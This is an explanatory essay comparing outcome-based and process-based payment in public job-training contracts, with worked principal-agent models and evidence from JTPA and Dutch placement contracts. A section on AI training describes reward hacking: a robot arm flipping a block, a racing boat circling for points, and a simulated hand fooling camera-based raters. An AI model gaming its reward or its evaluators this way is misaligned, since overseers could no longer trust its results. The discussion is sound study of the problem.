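# Paying for outcomes or for actions: what government contracts show about gaming, and what it means for training AI agents

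## Outcome payment, process payment and the ways of gaming them

Under payment by results, the buyer of a service pays for what the service achieves instead of the work that goes into it. An employment agency might earn a fee each time a client has held a job for six months, and nothing for the interviews and courses that came before. Governments have bought health care, foreign aid and help for unemployed people in this way for decades, and contractors have responded partly by working better and partly by finding cheaper ways to collect the fee. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related choice when they train a system to carry out tasks. They can score it on the final result or on the steps it takes to get there.

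Economists call the party that wants something done the *principal* and the party that does it the *agent*. The agent knows more than the principal about how the work is done. When a labour ministry hires an employment agency, the ministry is the principal and the agency is its agent. An *outcome payment* depends on a measured result, such as a client staying in work for six months. A *process payment* depends on the agent's actions, such as holding sessions or performing tests, regardless of the result. Many contracts mix the two, so it also matters how much of the agent's pay depends on the measured result. Economists call this a *high-powered incentive* when that share is large.

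A principal who could see everything the agent did, and who knew which actions work, would have little reason to pay for results. Clist and Verschoor (2014), in *The Conceptual Basis of Payment by Results*, a paper funded by Britain's aid programme, point out that when the principal can observe the agent's costly actions, an ordinary contract for those actions is enough. But the ministry cannot sit in on every interview, and an official who did might not be able to tell which interviews were useful. The ministry can much more easily check whether the client has a job.

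Even so, "the client has a job" has to be defined more precisely before a contract can pay for it. The Government Outcomes Lab's *Setting and measuring outcomes*, a guide from a research centre at Oxford University, separates the outcome (a young person is in employment) from the measure (an employer confirms it) and from the target that triggers payment (at least 16 hours a week, without a break, for a set period). The ministry wants the outcome but pays when the target is met, and most of what follows comes from the gap between the two.

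### Impact, and two clients

A client who finds a job after seeing an adviser might have found one anyway. The *impact* of the service on a person is Y1 − Y0, where Y1 is the person's result with the service and Y0 is the result the same person would have had without it. Nobody observes both numbers for one person, so an evaluator has to estimate Y0 from a comparison group, ideally one formed by lottery.

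This is why a government that wants impact usually ends up paying only for Y1, measured soon after the service ends (Barnow and Smith, 2004, *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*). *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) lists the practical reasons. Managers need feedback quickly, but impact estimates take years and cost far more than counting jobs in administrative records. The estimates also invite dispute, over statistical method if there was no lottery and over politics if there was one. The short horizon also does damage, because a course that sends someone back to college lowers their earnings this year but may raise them for the rest of their working life.

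Suppose, then, that a provider earns £4,000 for every client who finds a job, and that it has two clients on its books.

| | Easy client | Hard client |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job without the service (Y0) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a job with the service (Y1) | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Impact (Y1 − Y0) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Cost of serving | £100 | £700 |
| Expected income added by serving | £200 | £600 |
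| Expected profit if served | £2,500 | £100 |
| Expected profit if left alone | £2,400 | £200 |

Serving the easy client costs £100 and adds £200 of expected income (0.05 × £4,000), so the provider does it. Serving the hard client would raise the chance of finding work by three times as much, adding £600 of expected income, but it costs £700. The provider therefore does nothing and waits for the one-in-twenty chance that the client finds work alone. Giving little or no service to a hard case already accepted is called *parking*.

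If the fee for the hard client rises to £5,000 a job, serving that client adds £750 of expected income against the same £700 cost, so the provider gains by doing the work. Contract designers call paying more for harder clients *differential payment*, and Britain's Work Programme later tried it on a national scale.

*Cream-skimming* happens earlier, when the provider chooses its clients. A provider with one free place will choose the easy client, from whom it expects to make £2,500, over the hard one, from whom it expects at most £200. The £5,000 fee for hard clients is large enough to stop parking but far too small to stop cream-skimming, because it raises the expected profit on a well-served hard client to only £300. To stop cream-skimming, the principal would have to raise the fee to £16,000, which would make the two clients equally profitable, or take the choice of clients away from the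 provider.

Easy clients are so profitable because the principal is paying mostly for Y0. If the provider serves 100 of them, 65 find work and it collects £260,000. Sixty would have found work anyway, so the principal has paid £52,000 for each additional job, though it records a price of £4,000 per job.

Serving easy cases first can make sense. In the example, an additional job costs £2,000 of the provider's work when it comes from easy clients (£100 / 0.05) and about £4,670 when it comes from hard ones. A principal who wanted the most additional jobs from a limited amount of advisers' time would start with the easy clients, and would move on to the hard ones only if it valued a further job at more than £4,670. Heckman and colleagues point out that cream-skimming may promote efficiency if the people who would do well without a service also gain the most from it. Whether they do has to be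 checked in each case. If a principal wants to reach the people in greatest need for reasons of fairness, skimming defeats that purpose even where it is efficient. *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, treats the neglect of people who are harder to help as a perverse result of poor design.

Skimming and parking leave the record truthful, because every job the provider claims for is real. *Metric manipulation* alters the record, or the timing of what goes into it, without altering what anyone achieves. If a contract counts clients who are in work on the day the provider closes their file, a provider can collect more fees by holding each file open until the client happens to have a job and closing it that day, without changing anyone's prospects. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001), a survey of the economics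 of incentives, describes a commercial case in which division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying in advance for services they had not yet received, at some cost to the firm. An auditor can hope to catch this kind of manipulation by checking claims one by one, but could check every job a skimmer claims for and find nothing wrong.

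All of these are forms of *gaming*, which means raising the measure in ways that do not serve the goal behind it or that harm that goal.

### Several tasks and one measure

Until about 1990, most formal models of incentives treated the agent's work as a single quantity. More effort meant more output, and the main drawback of a strong incentive was that it made the agent's pay depend partly on luck. These models could not easily explain why so many people work for a fixed wage. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offered an explanation by modelling jobs with several parts. In such a job, pay not only makes the agent work harder but also draws the agent's attention towards the parts the principal can measure.

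Holmstrom and Milgrom open with the proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, so they prefer a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even when the test measures basic skills well, because the case for a flat salary depends on how badly the employer can measure the other work that competes for the teacher's time.

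In the starkest version of the result, a builder renovating a house divides time between careful, considerate work, which nobody can measure, and finishing on schedule, which is easy to measure. The job is worthless to the owner without some of the careful work. The builder doesn't mind doing some amount of work, and so will put in a certain number of hours for a flat fee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the builder will work eight hours a day without a bonus, and that the value of a day is the hours of care multiplied by the hours spent on keeping to schedule.

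On a flat fee, the builder is indifferent to how the eight hours are divided, and so follows the owner's request to spend four on care and four on the schedule, for a value of 4 × 4 = 16. If the owner adds any bonus for punctuality, however small, an hour spent on the schedule earns extra money and an hour of care doesn't, so the builder spends every hour on the schedule. The builder may well work ten hours instead of eight, but the value is 0 × 10 = 0. The owner therefore does best to offer no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

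This depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the builder finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. If doing one task made the other easier, rewarding the measurable task would also increase the unmeasured work, and a bonus would look better. The second is that the agent does a decent amount of work without a bonus. If the agent would do nothing for a flat fee, the principal would have no unmeasured work to lose by offering a bonus.

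Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe ways to address the problem without changing the bonus. The principal can split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one agent on strong incentives and the rest to another on a salary. It can also restrict what the agent may do. Forbidding a competing activity makes the wanted one more attractive, so rules can replace rewards where performance is hard to assess.

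A distorted measure does harm even when tasks do not compete for time. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that contracts that pay the agent for something other than the principal's real objective generally fall short of the ideal, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. Gibbons gives a two-task version simple enough to work by hand.

Let pay be a + b·m, where a is a fixed sum, m is the measure and b is the bonus per unit of m. The agent puts effort e1 into one task and e2 into another, at a personal cost of ½e1² + ½e2². Suppose the true value of the work is e1 + 3e2, while the measure is m = 3e1 + e2. Effort on either task raises both the true value and the measure, but the measure gives the first task three times the weight of the second, when the second is worth three times as much.

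The agent raises each effort until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which gives e1 = 3b and e2 = b. True value is then 3b + 3b = 6b, and the cost of the effort is 5b². The agent will not sign unless the fixed sum a makes up for any shortfall, so the principal ultimately bears that cost, and the contract produces a net value of 6b − 5b². With no bonus, net value is zero because this agent, unlike the builder, does nothing unprompted. Net value peaks at 1.8 when b = 0.6, falls to 1.0 at b = 1 and zero at b = 1.2, and is negative beyond that. By then the agent is working very hard, but mostly on the task that matters less. If the principal could pay for true value directly, the net value would be 5.

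For any weights, with f1 and f2 for the true value of the tasks and g1 and g2 for their place in the measure, the best bonus is

b* = (f1g1 + f2g2) / (g1² + g2²).

Two things lower the best bonus, b*. The first is scale. If effort moves the measure a great deal and true value only a little, a small bonus is enough. The second is poor alignment, meaning that the mix of tasks that best raises the measure differs from the mix that best raises true value. (Geometrically, b* is the length of the arrow f divided by the length of g, times the cosine of the angle between them.) If the measure counts two tasks equally and one does as much harm as the other does good, b* is 0, because the harm from the extra effort would cancel the good.

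Gibbons concludes from Baker's later work on this model that a measure can track the principal's goal closely and still be a bad thing to pay for. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price both rise in a boom and fall in a slump, so the two may move together for years. But a manager who gets a bonus for earnings still has an incentive to neglect long-term investment. Job counts and the true impact of an employment service could likewise rise and fall together with the local economy. Whether a measure is worth paying for depends on what people will do to raise it, and past correlation is weak evidence of that.

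### The case for each kind of payment

The usual argument for outcome payment is that it leaves the method to whoever knows it best. The principal sets the result and the price, and the provider can try things, drop what fails and adapt to each client. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) illustrates this with a construction firm that runs projects in Canada, where it knows the business well, and in Armenia, where it does not. Headquarters tells the Canadian manager what to do, checks that it is done and pays a salary with a small bonus. It does not know what the Armenian manager should do, so it leaves the decisions to the manager and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit.

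Process payment spares the agent risks beyond its control. A provider paid only for getting people into jobs can do everything right and still go bankrupt because a factory closed. It will want compensation for that risk, and Clist and Verschoor suggest that small organisations are likely to want the most, because one contract is a large part of their budget. Gibbons derives the standard formula for a single task, in which the best bonus is 1 / (1 + rσ²c″), where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the result and c″ is how steeply each further unit of effort gets harder. If rσ²c″ equals 1, the agent should keep half of each extra pound it produces. If σ² then doubles, the share drops to a third.

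Under the formula, outcome incentives should be weaker where luck plays a larger part. Prendergast's example implies they should be stronger, because in an uncertain setting the principal also does not know what to ask for. The evidence he collected does not favour the formula. Of eleven studies of executive pay, three found weaker incentives where risk was greater, three found stronger ones and five found no relationship. Among franchisees and sharecroppers, stronger incentives went with more risk. But Prendergast adds that the argument for paying on results in unfamiliar settings depends on a trustworthy measure of results, a condition that matters a good deal for public services. If the Armenian accounts are also easier to doctor than the Canadian ones, the advantage of paying on results there can disappear. Measures of outcomes may therefore be least reliable in the places where a principal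 has most need to pay for outcomes.

Process payment requires the principal to know what works. If a ministry pays for interviews that do not help people find jobs, it wastes its money, while the provider bears no risk. Providers can also game process payment. A provider paid by the number of sessions held can hold short, empty sessions with whichever clients turn up most reliably. The analysis of b and m still applies, with the number of sessions in place of m.

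Outcome contracts have a corresponding weakness. *Contractual Acrobatics*, a 2019 conference paper, calls them "inevitably underspecified", since the freedom of method that makes them attractive also lets the agent skim and park. How much harm this does depends partly on the agent's goals. Clist and Verschoor note that an outcome payment gives little direction to an agent who already shares the principal's goals, and the agent still has to carry the risk. The payment is most useful when their goals differ, but that is also when the agent has the most reason to game it.

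### Rewards in AI training

*Reinforcement learning* trains an AI system by trial and error. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many rounds, the system can become very good at earning reward. Researchers call a system trained this way an agent, much as economists use the term, but its reward is a signal for adjusting its behaviour, not a wage it can spend.

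The designer has to decide what to score. An *outcome reward* scores only the final result, such as whether the program runs, the answer is correct or the boat crosses the line. A *process reward* scores the steps along the way. For long written work, such as a mathematical argument, the scores may come from a *process reward model*, a second AI system trained to grade each step of the first one's work. As with payments, outcome rewards leave the method open, while process rewards require somebody to know which steps are good.

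*Reward hacking* is when a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as its designers intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), whose title is a slightly different name for the same thing, describes cases involving both outcome rewards and process rewards. In one case, the outcome reward was badly written. Researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face, instead of stacking it. In another case, the designers rewarded steps towards the outcome. A boat in a racing game received points for hitting green blocks along the course, which were meant to encourage it to make progress. It learned to circle, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and did not finish the race.

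Human judgement of the result can also be gamed. In one case, people watched a simulated hand on camera and rated whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to how the task was specified, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss.

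## US job training under the Job Training Partnership Act

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 created what became the largest federal training programme for poor Americans and tied part of the programme's money to results. More than 600 local centres ran the programme until a 1998 law replaced it. The centres took people with low family incomes or on means-tested benefits. They offered classroom training in a trade, subsidised training with an employer, or help looking for work, and bought most of these services from colleges, charities and firms.

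Congress wanted the training to raise clients' earnings and reduce their reliance on welfare. The one large experiment that measured this impact covered 16 centres, took seven years and by one estimate cost over $21 million (Courty and Marschke, 2003, *Making Government Accountable*). The Department of Labor therefore rewarded centres for how clients were doing when they left or soon afterwards. Because the experiment took place while these incentives were running, economists could later compare the results the government paid for with the impact it wanted.

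### How a centre earned its award

In the early years, a centre's score for adults depended mainly on the share of clients who had a job on the day it closed their files, the average hourly wage of those who did, and how much the centre spent per job. From 1988 states could also use results measured 13 weeks after clients left, such as the share in work and their weekly earnings. All of these except the cost measure were averages over the clients who left that year, so a centre that placed nine clients out of ten scored better than one that placed 80 out of 100. Centres could therefore gain by turning away less promising applicants and leaving money unspent. Mississippi set aside some of its award money for centres that spent at least 85 percent of their budgets.

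Each centre had its own target for each measure. For most measures the Department of Labor started from a level that three-quarters of centres had beaten in the previous two years. It then used a regression, a statistical estimate of how local conditions and client characteristics had affected past results, to adjust the target:

target = national starting point + sum of [weight × (centre's figure − national average)].

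Courty and Marschke (2011), in *The JTPA Incentive System*, give an example for 1987 of how a centre's target for employment at exit is adjusted. The target starts at 62.4 percent. Welfare recipients make up 35.0 percent of the centre's clients, compared with 29.8 percent nationally. Multiplying that 5.2-point difference by a weight of −0.276 lowers the target by 1.4 points. Local unemployment of 8.8 percent, compared with 8.0 percent nationally, lowers it by another half a point.

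Each state decided what a centre would get for meeting its targets. Indiana paid nothing to a centre that missed any target, Minnesota required five out of seven, and Iowa paid for each target separately. Georgia gave the full award for reaching the targets and nothing extra for exceeding them. In Illinois the award grew until results were 40 percent above target. Heckman and colleagues put the reward for a successful centre at up to 20 to 30 percent of its regular budget. Most awards were much smaller. The average in Courty and Marschke's data on 385 centres was 7 percent, although one centre received 57 percent.

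Very little of this money seems to have reached staff as pay. Centres could spend up to 30 percent of an award on salaries and bonuses, but only three of 30 administrators in one survey said they paid bonuses from it. Courty and Marschke suggest that managers wanted the awards anyway, because a bigger budget let them do more for clients and a good score brought professional recognition. Local mayors could also present a good score as proof that they were fighting poverty. Caseworkers had less reason to pursue an award that depended on the whole centre's performance.

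Some centres passed stronger versions of their own incentives on to their providers. The centre in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, hired providers on performance contracts. Heckman and colleagues summarise research there by Carolyn Heinrich, who found that a provider's past cost per placement was the most important factor in whether it won another contract. Managers also set providers much higher targets than the state had set the centre, which protected the centre if some providers fell short. Cragg (1993), in *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor*, reports that 78 percent of local areas used performance contracts, and that more than three-quarters of these contracts made at least a quarter of the payment depend on results. Many providers therefore had a larger share of their income at stake than the centres that hired them.

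### Short-run results and lasting gains

In the experiment, the National JTPA Study, researchers randomly divided accepted applicants into a group that could use the programme and a control group that could not for 18 months. They surveyed both groups after about 18 months and some people again after about 30 months. Comparing the two groups shows only the average impact.

Heckman and colleagues therefore worked with averages for 43 overlapping subgroups of adults, which they defined by characteristics such as age, race, schooling, welfare receipt and training centre. For each subgroup they estimated the programme's impact, allowing for the roughly four in ten people in the treatment group who never took part. They also reconstructed the short-run results that the government would have paid for. Then they fitted a line, separately for women and men:

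impact on the subgroup = constant + β × the subgroup's average on the short-run measure.

If paying for the measure steered centres towards the people who gained most, β would be positive and the subgroups would lie close to the line. The table gives β for the impact on earnings, in dollars, with the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) in brackets. R² is the share of the variation in impact that the measure accounts for.

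| Short-run measure | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit, per $1 | −578 (304), R² 0.08 | −1,730 (1,281), R² 0.04 | 465 (395), R² 0.03 | −1,406 (1,653), R² 0.02 |
| Employment at exit, per 10 points | −12 (94), R² 0.00 | −207 (393), R² 0.01 | 254 (138), R² 0.08 | 367 (587), R² 0.01 |
| Weekly earnings at 13 weeks, per $10 | −37 (88), R² 0.00 | −121 (365), R² 0.00 | 67 (74), R² 0.02 | −208 (318), R² 0.01 |
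| Employment at 13 weeks, per 10 points | 151 (148), R² 0.02 | −187 (624), R² 0.00 | 258 (249), R² 0.03 | 1,872 (984), R² 0.08 |

In the first entry, the programme raised women's earnings over 18 months by $578 less in subgroups whose average wage on leaving was $1 an hour higher. The exit wage accounted for only 8 percent of the differences in impact between subgroups. The most encouraging figure is for men at 30 months. The programme raised their earnings by $1,872 more in subgroups whose employment rate at 13 weeks was 10 percentage points higher, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

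Heckman and colleagues ran the same regressions for the impact on employment, which makes 32 coefficients in all. Twenty are negative. Only one, also negative, is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and one or two in 32 would be by chance. The results are therefore poor evidence on whether the measures pointed centres towards the right people or the wrong ones. Heckman and colleagues conclude that the correlation with long-term impact is essentially zero. But their estimates of impact for each subgroup are noisy, especially at 30 months, when the sample was much smaller. That noise would lower R² even if the true relationship were fairly strong, so they could have missed a moderate link.

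However, there are good reasons to expect a weak link between short-run results and the effect of training. People who would have found work anyway count as successes, and training that leads to further study counts against the centre. Suppose two women finish a bookkeeping course. One takes a shop job she could have had without it. The other discovers that she is good at accounts and enrols at a community college for two years. At 13 weeks the centre records a success for the first woman and a failure for the second, although the course has changed only the second woman's prospects.

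Five other studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed had results ranging from mixed to strongly negative. The most favourable came from a scheme that trained welfare recipients for a single occupation, home health care. Heckman and colleagues point out that this training did not prompt people to go on to further study, so early results were a better guide there. In JTPA, measures taken 13 weeks after exit were usually worse predictors than measures taken on the day of exit, and the measures often predicted gains over 30 months less well than gains over 18. Even 30 months may be too short for someone who has spent two years at college to have gained much from it.

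### Whom the centres enrolled

Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond compared people who enrolled in Tennessee in 1987 with everyone who was eligible. They estimated that if eligible people had enrolled at random, the share placed in jobs would have fallen from 70.7 to 61.6 percent. Heckman and colleagues call this modest evidence of cream-skimming, partly because the difference reflects both the choices of staff and those of eligible people who never applied.

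Heckman and Smith tried to separate the effects of staff's choices from those of applicants' own choices by following the steps into the programme at four centres. Many people with fewer than ten years of schooling had never heard of JTPA, and caseworkers had little to do with that. Staff had the most influence over the last step, from acceptance to enrolment. At that step, Black applicants, people without a high school education, people from poorer families and people without recent work were less likely to enrol, though some of them may have dropped out by choice.

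Caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, did the opposite of cream-skimming. Heckman, Smith and Taber predicted each applicant's earnings after training and found that staff favoured those with the lowest predictions, which made the centre's targets harder to reach. The researchers attribute this to a preference for helping the worst-off. They found only weak evidence that caseworkers also favoured the people who would gain most from training. This was one centre among more than 600, but it shows that professional motives can outweigh an incentive, at least when the money goes to the organisation and little of it reaches the person choosing applicants.

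The adjusted targets were meant to make skimming less attractive by changing a centre's target by a set amount for each kind of client it enrolled. Suppose a centre with 100 places replaces someone who is not on welfare with someone who is. With a weight of −0.276, its employment target falls by 0.276 points. If the new client's chance of a job is 20 points lower, the centre's expected employment rate falls by only 0.20 points, so the centre does better against its target. If the chance is 40 points lower, the rate falls by 0.40 points and the centre does worse. The adjustment therefore rewards a centre for taking welfare recipients but leaves it with a reason to pick the most employable ones. *Curbing Cream-Skimming* (Courty, Kim and Marschke, 2011) found that when the adjustment for a group became more generous, caseworkers enrolled more people from it, and the additional recruits performed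 worse than those they had already been taking. This reduced skimming between groups, but caseworkers could still skim within them.

Heckman and colleagues estimated how skimming affected the programme's total earnings gain. They ranked the treatment and control groups by earnings and compared people at the same rank, which assumes that training does not change the order. Among women, the gain was zero for the bottom fifth, who had no earnings with or without the programme, and then roughly constant up to the 90th percentile. Over most of that range, choosing women with better prospects would have made little difference to the total gain. By this estimate, serving only the bottom fifth would have produced no earnings gain.

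Comparisons by client characteristics were less consistent. Over 30 months the programme raised the earnings of women on welfare by an estimated $3,624 and lowered those of other women by $947. Skimming among women would therefore have been inefficient, because those on welfare had poorer job prospects. Over 18 months, men who already had jobs gained $2,839 while men outside the labour force lost $2,194, so skimming among men would have helped. Only five of the 32 comparisons showed statistically significant differences. Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream-skimming in JTPA brought only modest gains or losses in efficiency, and that objections to it must rest on fairness. They also acknowledge that samples of this size could have missed substantial efficiency losses from skimming among women.

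Cragg studied the incentives by comparing states. Where states put a larger share of their budgets into awards, or required centres to pass more targets, centres enrolled people with more work experience. Some of this selection worked against the programme's goals. Yet earnings also grew more in those states, and in Cragg's simulation the benefit from stronger incentives far outweighed the harm from selection. The states' policies were not assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment provides. It is compatible with the findings of Heckman and colleagues, because even if a measure is useless for identifying who will gain from a service, it can still make staff work harder for the people they enrol.

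### Holding files open

Under the programme that JTPA replaced, centres could keep clients enrolled indefinitely. The Department of Labor found that some stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with the programme. JTPA therefore required centres to close a client's file after 90 days without service. The Department wanted to give staff time to find the client a job, but the rule also let them choose the day on which the client's employment would count.

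A training centre could maximise its measured employment rate by choosing when to close each client's file. If the client had a job when training ended, the centre would close the file at once, before the client could lose the job. Otherwise, it would wait and close the file on the client's first day of work, or on day 90 if the client had found none. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that centres in the National JTPA Study did this. In a 2011 volume edited by Heckman and colleagues, they report that the practice raised the measured employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent. Some clients did find work during the waiting period, but centres would not have recorded the rise if they had reported every client on the last day of training.

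Waiting also let a centre choose whether to count some failures in the current financial year or the next. At the end of the year, it usually had some clients who had finished training, had no job and had not yet reached day 90. Suppose the target is 60 percent, and the centre has closed 200 files and has 20 of these clients waiting.

If 140 of the 200 had jobs, the centre can close all 20 remaining files and still pass, with 140 / 220 = 64 percent. If only 110 had jobs, the centre has already failed, so it should also close all 20 and start the new year without them. If 126 had jobs, it is passing with 63 percent but has little room. Closing all 20 would bring the rate down to 57 percent. With Ne for the number of closed files with a job, N for all closed files and S for the target, the number of failures it can afford is

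Ne / S − N = 126 / 0.6 − 200 = 10.

It should close ten files now and hold the other ten over.

Courty and Marschke also found this pattern. Towards the end of the year, centres that were far above or far below the target closed the files of unemployed clients sooner. This is unlikely to have served the clients, whose need for help did not depend on the centre's score.

Courty and Marschke argue that timing the paperwork also harmed training. If it had affected only the scores, the Department could have corrected for it by discounting them. The programme raised earnings less at centres that did more of this timing, which they take as a sign that managing the files used up staff time. This comparison is not decisive on its own, because a badly run centre might both manipulate its figures and train people poorly. Their evidence from June, the last month of the programme year, is more persuasive.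 Centres were more likely to cut training short in June, and people in training that month gained less from the programme.

### Once a measure earns money

Researchers usually cannot watch staff deciding when to close a file, so Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, proposed a test that needs only results. They infer that agents are gaming a measure if its correlation with the true goal falls after payment begins. Before anyone pays for employment rates, a centre with a high rate may well train people effectively. Once the rate earns money, some centres will raise it in easier ways, and if those ways take effort from training, the centres with the highest rates may even have the smallest impact.

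In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), Courty and Marschke applied the test to JTPA's introduction of the 13-week measures and found some evidence of such a fall in the correlation. The test requires estimates of impact from both before and after the change, which few programmes have. A change in the local economy could also alter the correlation. No one can tell from data collected before payment starts how easily agents will manipulate a measure, so Courty and Marschke conclude that the only way to find out is to try it.

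They describe JTPA's history as a series of such trials, in which the Department set a measure, centres learned to game it and the Department changed the rules. The next big revision after the 90-day rule came around 1990, when the Department began replacing measures taken at exit with measures taken 13 weeks later. It hoped to discourage quick placements that did nothing to improve clients' skills. The new measures also covered earnings and weeks worked over a period, so centres had less control over the result than when they could choose the day of measurement.

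Courty and Marschke surveyed the 16 centres from the experiment, and nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part said staff had begun monitoring clients until the 13-week check. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances during that time, and some pressed employers to keep clients on. One called clients in the tenth week and urged anyone without a job to find one by the thirteenth. All the administrators said contact stopped after the thirteenth week. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, but centres timed it to the measurement date rather than to clients' needs.

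The Department also dropped the measure of cost per job, because officials believed that it discouraged longer training. Centres then provided more classroom vocational training, as expected. But Marschke found that, of the main kinds of training offered, this one raised earnings the least, so dropping the measure lowered the programme's impact and offset the benefit of the move to 13 weeks. The cost measure had apparently discouraged centres from providing an expensive service that did little for clients. The organisations that sold classroom training had lobbied for the change, so the Department may not have been acting only on what it had learned.

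Courty and Marschke suggested checking each client on a random date within a long period, so that centres, not knowing the date, would have to try to keep clients in work throughout. The programme that replaced JTPA in 2000 kept a fixed date but moved it to six months after exit. It also added a measure of how much clients' earnings had risen since before they enrolled. This comes closer to measuring the training's impact, but people often enter training just after their earnings have dropped, and those earnings tend to recover even if the training achieves nothing. In 2002 government auditors reported that the need to meet performance levels might still be the main factor in who received services.

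## Paying providers only for job placements in the Netherlands, and a trial in France

JTPA awards were a small addition to most centres' budgets, but the Dutch government paid some contractors only if they placed clients in jobs.

From 2002 to 2005, the Dutch benefits administration relied solely on private providers for job-search help, training and subsidised work for people on unemployment or disability insurance. Under the usual contract, a provider received about half its fee as a fixed sum and the rest when the client found a job. In 2002, a new conservative government announced that it wanted to pay the whole fee on placement, known as "no cure, no pay". These contracts covered almost no new clients in 2002, 35 percent in 2003 and 55 percent in 2005.

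In *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, Koning and Heinrich (2013) could compare the old and new contracts because the two ran side by side. Their data cover 243,830 clients in 8,510 groups. The administration assigned each group, made up of one type of client, to one provider in one region, at one time and on one set of terms. There were 18 broad types, such as disabled people with good job prospects or unemployed people over 50. Providers could choose which contracts to bid for, but they could not negotiate the payment terms, which the administration fixed before inviting bids. When they bid, they knew the type of client and the expected size of the group but not who would be in it.

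Comparing the two contracts' placement rates directly would be misleading, because the administration mostly reserved full payment on placement for people who were likely to find work. Providers placed 42.9 percent of clients when the whole fee depended on placement and 31.6 percent when only part of it did. The administration made the whole fee depend on placement for 63 percent of unemployed people with good prospects, 24 percent of disabled people with good prospects, and nobody in the groups for mental impairments or for unemployed people over 50.

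Koning and Heinrich therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the placement rate rises from 40 to 45 percent for a type of client that moves to the new terms, and from 25 to 28 percent for a type that stays on the old ones. The estimated effect of the new terms is 5 − 3 = 2 points. Their full model was

placement rate = a × (1 if the whole fee depends on placement, otherwise 0) + client type + time trend + other characteristics of the group,

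where a is the effect of the new terms. The estimate is only right if both types would otherwise have followed the same trend. When Koning and Heinrich gave the types that moved to the new terms a trend of their own, the result hardly changed.

### More placements, in shorter jobs

The table gives the estimated effect of moving to full payment on placement, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

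| | All clients | Unemployed | Disabled | Groups under 50 | Groups of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent back by the provider | 0.6 (0.4) | −0.1 (0.2) | 1.4 (0.2) | 1.2 (0.4) | 0.4 (0.4) |
| Did not start, recorded as the client's doing | 2.2 (1.4) | −0.1 (1.2) | 5.5 (1.9) | 5.1 (2.4) | 1.6 (1.2) |
| Placed in a job | 2.1 (1.0) | 2.8 (1.1) | 1.2 (1.7) | −0.1 (1.7) | 2.7 (0.9) |
| Job contract of 6 to 12 months | 2.8 (0.9) | 2.3 (0.9) | 3.3 (0.8) | 1.5 (1.1) | 3.1 (0.9) |
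| Job contract over 12 months | −0.6 (0.7) | 0.5 (0.4) | −2.1 (1.2) | −1.6 (1.1) | −0.4 (0.6) |

Placements rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the whole gain came from jobs with contracts of six to 12 months. Placements in longer jobs did not increase, and among disabled clients they may have fallen. Koning and Heinrich had no data on what happened after the shorter jobs ended. A short job can lead to a permanent one, but Koning and Heinrich describe the research on how often this happens as mixed.

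Providers could send back clients they considered unsuitable. The administration set no formal limit, but a provider that sent back too many hurt its chances of winning further contracts. Providers returned only 2.2 percent of clients overall. Under the new terms, that share rose by about one extra client for every eight groups, which could easily be chance. Among disabled clients, there was a clear rise of 1.4 percentage points.

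A much larger number of clients never started, although the provider had not sent them back. Some had already found work, and for others the administration had not approved a plan. These cases did not count against the provider, so a provider that wanted to avoid a client was better off discouraging the person than formally returning them. Among disabled clients, this category grew by 5.5 points under the new terms. Koning and Heinrich think some of it may have been hidden cream-skimming, though they cannot confirm that from the records. If the cause had been clients finding work before the programme began, one would expect at least as large a rise among unemployed people, and there was none.

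### Looking for parking in search times

Nobody recorded how much help each client received, so Koning and Heinrich looked for parking in the time that successful clients took to find work. Suppose two providers each have ten easy clients and ten hard ones, and each places 12 of the 20. The first divides its effort evenly and places eight easy clients after an average of 200 days and four hard ones after 400, for an overall average of 267 days. The second concentrates on the easy clients and places all ten after an average of 150 days, while two hard clients find work after 400, for an overall average of 192 days. The provider that parks its hard clients has the same placement rate, but its successful clients find work sooner on average.

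A provider may also have quicker successes because it is better at helping everyone, in which case its placement rate should be higher too. Koning and Heinrich allowed for this by calculating how much the rise in placements would have shortened searches by itself:

expected change in search time = change in search time per point of placement rate × effect of the new terms on the placement rate.

Any further shortening would point to parking. The calculation predicted that successful searches would become about 4.8 percent shorter across all clients. They became about 3.4 percent shorter, so there was no sign of parking. But the standard error was 5.9 points, so the test could have missed a moderate amount of it.

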